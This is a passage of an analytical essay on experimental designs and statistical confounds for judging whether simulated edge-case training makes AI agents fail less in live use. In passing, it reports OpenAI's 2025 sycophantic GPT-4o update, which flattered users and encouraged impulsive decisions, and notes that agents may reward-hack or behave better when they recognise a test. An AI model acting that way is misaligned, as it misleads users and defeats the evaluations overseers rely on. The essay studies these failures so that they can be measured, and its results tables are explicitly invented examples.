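Comparing a trained agent with its predecessor can't show that edge cases made the difference, because any extra training might have helped. A better experiment would start with one model and make four versions:

| Arm | Extra training | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Shows how the starting model does over the same period |
| 2 | Ordinary simulated cases | Shows what more practice does by itself |
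| 3 | Edge cases found by the simulator | Tests the claim |
| 4 | Logged real failures | Shows whether real failures make better training material |

The comparison between arms 3 and 2 matters most. In Yu and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, a similar comparison showed that most of the gain didn't come from targeting failures.

"Equal training" has to mean the same training method, reward, computing time and number of different cases. If the developer has logged only 2,000 real failures, arms 2 and 3 should also use 2,000 cases. Otherwise the experiment will partly measure the benefit of more data. The prompt, tools and surrounding software should also be the same in every arm.

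The developer should also train each version several times from different random starting points. Yan and colleagues' two classifiers classified a tenth of the images differently, although nobody intended them to differ. Some negative flips will therefore appear after any retraining, and those in arm 3 are worrying only if they outnumber those in arm 2.

The developer assigns users to the four arms at random and runs all four at the same time. Assigning users rather than sessions keeps anyone from switching agents halfway through a problem. This design also balances the arms for changes that affect everyone, such as a busy season.

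Before the test starts, the developer writes down what counts as a failure, how severe each kind is and which comparisons it will make. It also needs a rule for identifying edge cases by the situation rather than by how the agent handled it. For example, the rule could define an edge case as "a customer who already has a replacement card in the post", but not as "a conversation in which the agent got confused about a replacement", because a better agent would have fewer of those conversations.

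The grader shouldn't know which arm a session came from, and people should check a sample of the grades. The share of grades that match is a poor check when failures are rare. If 2% of sessions fail, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect one 98% of the time. Chance-corrected measures give that grader a score of about 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no chance-corrected measure. It proposes a minimum score of 0.80 for grades that decide whether an agent is released.

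Finally, the developer should keep whole families of edge cases out of training. Suppose a bank's simulator finds problems with duplicate cards, cards that arrive damaged and customers who move house during a delivery. If the bank trains the agent on some duplicate-card cases and tests it on others, the agent may do well only because it has learned to check for duplicates. If the bank trains it on duplicate and damaged cards, and it also gets better at handling customers who move, which it wasn't trained on, it has learned something more general. Goel and colleagues' experiment with bent plugs lacked this test.

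Detecting a fall from 1.0% to 0.8% would take about 47,000 sessions per arm, or 190,000 in total. This assumes that the developer compares arm 3 with each of the others and tightens the significance level to allow for three comparisons. Cursor or Nubank could probably run an experiment of this size, but a hospital billing line with 9,000 enquiries a month would need almost two years.

### What the results could show

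These invented results extend the central example:

| Extra training | Edge-case failures | Ordinary failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.0% | 2.56% |
| Ordinary simulated cases | 22% | 1.9% | 2.30% |
| Simulator-found edge cases | 10% | 2.5% | 2.65% |
| Logged real failures | 12% | 2.0% | 2.20% |

Edge-case training cuts edge-case failures by 20 percentage points, but ordinary practice would have cut them by 8, so choosing edge cases accounts for the other 12. This is evidence that training on simulated failures helps the agent in live use. But the version trained on edge cases also fails most often overall, so the developer shouldn't release it as it is. Mixing more ordinary cases into the training might keep most of the benefit.

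Results like these would support the claim that training on simulated edge cases reduces live failures:

- The edge-case arm fails less often than the ordinary-practice arm on live edge cases.
- It also does better on families of edge cases that it never practised.
- Its total failures, weighted by severity, are lower too.
- Replays show no more negative flips than ordinary practice causes.
- The kinds of failure that improved most in simulation also improved most in live use, with a transfer ratio clearly above zero.

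Other results would undermine it:

- Ordinary practice helps just as much, which would mean that finding edge cases added nothing.
- Failures fall in simulation but not in live use, in a test large enough to have detected a worthwhile change.
- The agent improves only on near copies of its training cases.
- New failures on ordinary cases cancel out the gain.

If training on logged real failures worked much better than training on simulated ones, simulation could still reduce failures in real use, but there would be less reason to build the simulator. It might still be worth building for failures that are too dangerous to wait for.

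A result with a wide confidence interval wouldn't belong on either list. If the interval runs from a 30% fall in failures to a 20% rise, the experiment was too small to show whether failures fell.

### Staged release and what A/B tests miss

Most developers release an update in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits the damage from a regression while the developer looks for it. Suppose the agent in the central example handles 100,000 sessions a day. At full release, the update would cause about 490 extra failures a day on ordinary cases. At 1%, it would take two weeks to collect the 14,000 sessions needed to detect the problem, and the update would cause about 70 extra failures in that time.

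A small first stage provides little information about rare failures. If one session in 100,000 ends in a serious mistake, 14,000 sessions have only about a 13% chance of including one.

A staged release also finds only what the developer measures, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through four kinds of check:

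- Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests that decided the release tracked sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called the release the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

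The problem with the A/B test was what it measured, not the random assignment. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. People may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them, so these measures could improve as the model got worse. OpenAI had also added the same kind of ratings to the training reward, and thinks this probably made the sycophancy worse. A test that scores an agent on what its training rewarded is unlikely to show that the reward was wrong.

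Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update involved training on simulated edge cases, but such training could fail in the same way if both the simulated customers and the live survey reward an agent for sounding reassuring. A live test should therefore include at least one measure that wasn't used in training, such as whether the customer had to contact the bank again within a month.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which users could give direct feedback. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so it's important to test the finished version as well as its parts.

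OpenAI noticed the problem within about three days, partly because it affected so many conversations. Subtler regressions can take much longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes about a month of investigation into complaints that its coding agent had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes: a different default for how much the model reasons, a bug that dropped its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. A developer that had retrained the model in the same weeks could easily have blamed the training.

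Withdrawing an update can also cause regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* finds that reversing a successful upgrade can cause many more than the upgrade did. In the central example, restoring the old agent would prevent 490 ordinary failures per 100,000 sessions but bring back 400 edge-case failures.

If the developer can recognise edge cases before the agent acts, it could send those to the new version and the rest to the old one. The overall failure rate would then be 2.16% (0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 2.0%), lower than with either version alone. Sheng and Lu tried a similar approach as a proof of concept, sending risky cases back to the old model. The benefit depends on how accurately the developer can identify edge cases in advance.

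## Other explanations for an improvement

None of the developers discussed so far has published a four-arm experiment, so when failures fall after simulated training, something else may have caused the fall. Most of these other causes, called confounds, make training look more effective than it is, but some hide a real benefit.

### Retesting the cases that failed

Suppose a developer runs an agent once on 1,000 simulated scenarios, and the agent has a 10% chance of failing each one. About 100 runs fail. The developer trains the agent on those 100 scenarios, then tests it on them again. Even if the training did nothing, only about 10 will fail, an apparent reduction of 90%.

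The agent failed those 100 scenarios by chance, and they were no harder than the others. If the developer also reran the 900 scenarios that had passed, about 90 would now fail, bringing the total back to about 100 failures.

Regression to the mean can also explain an improvement, because cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a more ordinary one next time. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents' children are, on average, shorter than their parents. *Implementation Science Workshop* describes the same problem in programmes for the patients who use the most health care. Those patients will probably use less the following year anyway, so a programme that enrols them can appear to work even if it has no effect.

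Agents usually fail some scenarios much more reliably than others, which makes the illusion smaller. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of failing scenario i, then rerunning the failures with the same agent gives

apparent reduction = 1 − (Σpᵢ² ÷ Σpᵢ)

If an agent has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 scenarios, it fails about 100 in the first run. Rerunning only those 100 produces about 10 failures, an apparent reduction of 90% even though the agent hasn't changed. If the agent instead always fails 50 of the scenarios and has a 5% chance of failing each of the other 950, the first run produces about 98 failures and the rerun about 52, an apparent reduction of 46%.

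Rerunning the old agent on the same failures corrects for this and takes little effort. If the old agent now fails 52 and the trained agent fails 20, training accounts for the drop from 52 to 20, not the whole drop from 98. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) used a similar control to test whether language models benefit from revising their answers. Over ten runs, revised answers were never significantly better than answers the model wrote from scratch on a second attempt.

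This bias matters most when developers train on the cases their agent currently fails, as OpenAI did with Atlas. Choosing those cases is sensible, but fewer of the same attacks would succeed in a retest even without the training. Testing with new attacks from the same search would be fairer.

Conversely, retesting only the cases that passed makes performance seem to drop when it hasn't. When Cacioli compared successive Llama and Qwen models, the newer models mostly did better on questions the older ones usually got wrong, and worse on questions they usually got right. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern, but it doesn't explain why the two families got worse at different subjects, so chance alone can't account for all of the changes.

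The same thing can happen in live use. Developers are most likely to start fixing an agent after an unusually bad week, and the next week will probably be better whatever they do. They can check for this by keeping some users on the old agent during the same weeks.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

The best of several noisy scores is probably too good, a bias known as the winner's curse. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, then on average

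exaggeration of the best score = κ × standard error

where κ is about 1.0 for the best of 4 candidates, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 2.0 for the best of 29. Nubank's 29 configurations had about 550 simulated conversations each. If every configuration really failed 20% of the time, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The best one would appear to fail only about 16.5% of the time, even though it was no better than the rest.

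Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites. The best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher than they did on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that were not used to choose them.

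The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, which means many that seemed better had scored well by chance.

Testing the original and final versions on questions never used for selection removes the bias on average. When Hu and Tang did this with 64 questions, a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds a similar limit in model leaderboards, where a statistical correction reduces the inflated scores but can't reliably rank nearly tied models.

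Reinforcement learning involves the same kind of choice, because developers save many versions of a model during training and usually keep the one with the best test score. If they also use that score to report the simulated gain, the transfer ratio will be too low. Suppose training improves an agent by 10 points both in simulation and with users, but luck adds 5 points to the winning simulated score. The ratio comes out as 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, instead of 1, so a third of the gain seems to have been lost in real use when it was only luck in the simulated score.

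A live test of the chosen version avoids this bias because it uses new conversations. But the bias returns if the developer runs ten live tests and publishes only the best result.

### Changes released together

When companies release an agent trained in simulation, they usually make other changes at the same time. The retrained Atlas agent, for example, came with stronger safeguards. A filter that blocks suspicious pages would reduce harmful actions even if the agent were as easy to fool as before.

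Suppose a developer releases a new base model and simulated training at the same time. These invented failure rates show what each contributes:

| | Without simulated training | With simulated training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| New base model | 2.5% | 2.3% |

After changing the model and adding simulated training, the developer sees failures fall from 4.0% to 2.3%, a drop of 1.7 points. But simulated training removes only 0.4 points with the old model and 0.2 with the new one, which already handles some of the cases that the training fixes. Testing each model with and without simulated training separates the effects of the two changes.

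When a company releases simulation training together with other changes, the training usually looks more effective than it is, because most of the other changes are also meant to help. A bug in another part of the release can also hide a benefit of the training.

### Different users and different tasks

An agent's failure rate can change without a new model, as it did at OpenAI. One possible reason is that people start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues list causes of such shifts, including world events, seasonal habits, new applications and new tools from other companies. A change in privacy rules can also affect which conversations a developer can count.

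In the central example from the previous section, the old agent fails 30% of edge cases and 2.0% of ordinary ones. If edge cases fall from 2% of traffic to 1%, the overall failure rate drops from 2.56% to 2.28%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If edge cases became more common instead, a useful update could look harmful.

Running the old and new versions at the same time, with users randomly assigned to each, prevents a change in the mix of cases from being mistaken for an improvement. If that isn't possible, the developer can calculate what the new version's failure rate would have been with the old mix of cases. This calculation corrects only for differences the developer knows how to classify.

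Users can also learn which tasks an agent does badly and stop giving it those tasks. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 monthly requests are address changes, which its agent always gets wrong, and the agent fails 2% of the other 950. That makes 69 failures, or 6.9%. If 40 of the customers with address changes phone the bank the next month instead, only 29 of the remaining 960 requests fail, or 3.0%. The failure rate has fallen by more than half even though the agent is no better, and the bank has 40 more calls to answer.

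Random assignment doesn't fully solve this problem. In a long A/B test, customers with the worse agent have more reason to avoid it, so its failure rate falls and the better agent's advantage seems to shrink. The bank should therefore follow everyone it assigned to each agent and count the problems they bring to other channels, such as the phone line.

### Failures that drop out of the count

Changing the grader can make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of sessions both before and after training. If the old grader caught 90% of failures and the new one catches 70%, the measured rate falls from 0.9% to 0.7%. An improvement can also look smaller than it is if people watch more closely after an update, as they probably did after Waymo's school bus fix.

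Using the same grader for both versions helps but may not be enough, because the new version's failures may be harder to spot. An agent trained with an automated judge may learn to make mistakes that the judge misses. People who check the grades should therefore also look at sessions that the grader passed.

An apparent improvement can also result from recording failures for only a short time. Jackson and colleagues explain that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A bug that a programmer discovers a week later may never be included in that feedback. If training replaces obvious bugs with subtle ones, the measured result can improve while the code gets worse.

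Human review can also explain an improvement. Suppose a bank starts requiring an employee to approve every replacement card in the same month that it retrains its agent. Fewer customers get duplicate cards, but the agent may be ordering as many as before. The bank should count the agent's mistakes before the employee corrects them.

If employees were already reviewing the agent's orders, their checks could instead hide a real benefit of training. Suppose training cuts the agent's duplicate orders from 100 a month to 50, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The number reaching customers would fall only from 10 to 5, which could easily be chance, even though the reviewers' work would be easier.

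### Teams that simulate more

Companies that use simulation heavily may have more reliable agents than companies that don't. But they may also have more engineers, better monitoring and more money for the best models. A comparison between companies would include the effects of these advantages in the estimated effect of simulation.

A single company can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which failures to train on. Suppose it lists 40 kinds of failure, trains the agent on simulated cases of 20 chosen at random, and leaves the other 20 alone. Both groups then involve the same team, model and users. If the chosen 20 become rarer in live use than the others by more than chance would explain, the training probably helped.

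This design requires far fewer resources than the four-arm experiment, but it can understate the benefit. An agent that learns to check the bank's records before ordering a card may also make fewer mistakes with address changes, which the comparison would count as improvement that happened without training. The design also works only if engineers don't give the chosen 20 extra attention in other ways.

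### Learning the simulator instead of the task

Some misleading improvements come from the training itself. The agent may learn the simulator's quirks, behave better when it recognises a test, or earn the reward without doing the task (reward hacking). Each of these raises the simulated score more than it helps users. More simulation won't necessarily solve the problem, since Cursor says that creating synthetic tasks at scale can cause unexpected reward hacking.

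Testing an agent in an unfamiliar simulator helps show whether it has learned the quirks of the one it trained in. It is less helpful when an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because the agent may recognise the second simulator too. That behaviour can only be tested properly in real use. To catch reward hacking, the test in real use also needs a measure that wasn't part of the reward.

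### Loss of earlier skills

Training on narrow tasks can also damage skills that the developer doesn't test. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time, then tested it in four others. After the model was trained on BabyAI, a simple game played on a grid, its score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

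BabyAI gives the agent a list of possible actions at every step. The researchers think the agent came to depend on this list, which the shop doesn't provide. A bank's agent could come to depend on a list in the same way if its simulator always listed the actions that would work.

This was the worst result. Of the model's 20 scores in environments it hadn't trained on, 15 rose and 5 fell, with an average gain of 3.4 points. A smaller model given the same BabyAI training improved from 15.3 to 28.4 in the shop. Agents also lost little of what they had learned in one environment when they trained in a second. For example, an agent trained in the shop scored 86.5 there, and 86.3 after further training on a crafting game.

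In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that an agent gains and then loses during a single training run. They saved 100 versions of a small search agent and tested each on the same held-out questions. The final version answered 2,808 questions correctly, but 4,553 questions were each answered correctly by at least three of the saved versions.

Much of that difference may be luck. If each of the 100 versions had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, there would be an 88% chance that at least three got it right, even though none had learned the answer. Some of the loss does seem real. In a separate run with the same base model, further training with earlier versions as teachers raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 35.6% to 38.4%.

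The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of trained models and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on the same new tasks. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the probabilities of the model's outputs. A developer that uses reinforcement learning therefore has less reason to worry about forgetting, but still needs to test ordinary cases that were not part of the training.

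### Benefits that a comparison can miss

A real improvement can be hard to detect when failures are rare. Suppose training cuts a serious failure from four per million sessions to two. In a test with a million sessions for each agent, the trained agent would still have at least as many of these failures as the untrained one about 27% of the time, so that result would be almost no evidence about whether the training worked.

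A session in which the agent avoids a failure also looks like any other successful session. Counting complaints therefore can't show how often the bank's agent notices yesterday's card order and doesn't place another. The bank can instead compare how often each version of the agent orders a duplicate when a replacement is already in the post.

Simulation can also help in ways that an experiment on training would miss. Alcobaça and colleagues report that Nubank's simulations exposed a setup that lacked the software for reading the model's tool requests. Engineers would fix such a problem for every version of an agent. An A/B test between trained and untrained versions would then show no difference, even though simulation had prevented failures in both.

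### What each design rules out

The table covers the main cases in which an agent improved or its developer released a fix. "Yes" means the study's design rules out the confound as the main explanation. The selection column covers both retested failures and the choice of the best candidate. "Partly" in the detection column means both sides were measured in similar ways, but some failures could still have gone uncounted. "Partly" in the bundled changes column means the amount of extra training may have differed. A row of "yes" doesn't mean the study tested edge-case training in live use. For example, Suh and colleagues compared simulated users in general, and Yu and colleagues tested robot arms in a laboratory.

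| Case | Selection | Bundled changes | Different users or tasks | Changed detection | Simulator's quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants tested on people (Suh and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot arm, failure-centred against broad training (Yu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot arm with bent plugs, physical trials (Goel and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
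| Two-legged robot on five surfaces (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nubank's two live tests | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cursor's live test of Composer 1.5 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI's attack tests, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Salesforce's rise from 19% to 88% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Waymo's crash record against human drivers | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
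| Waymo's school bus update | No | No | No | No | Yes |
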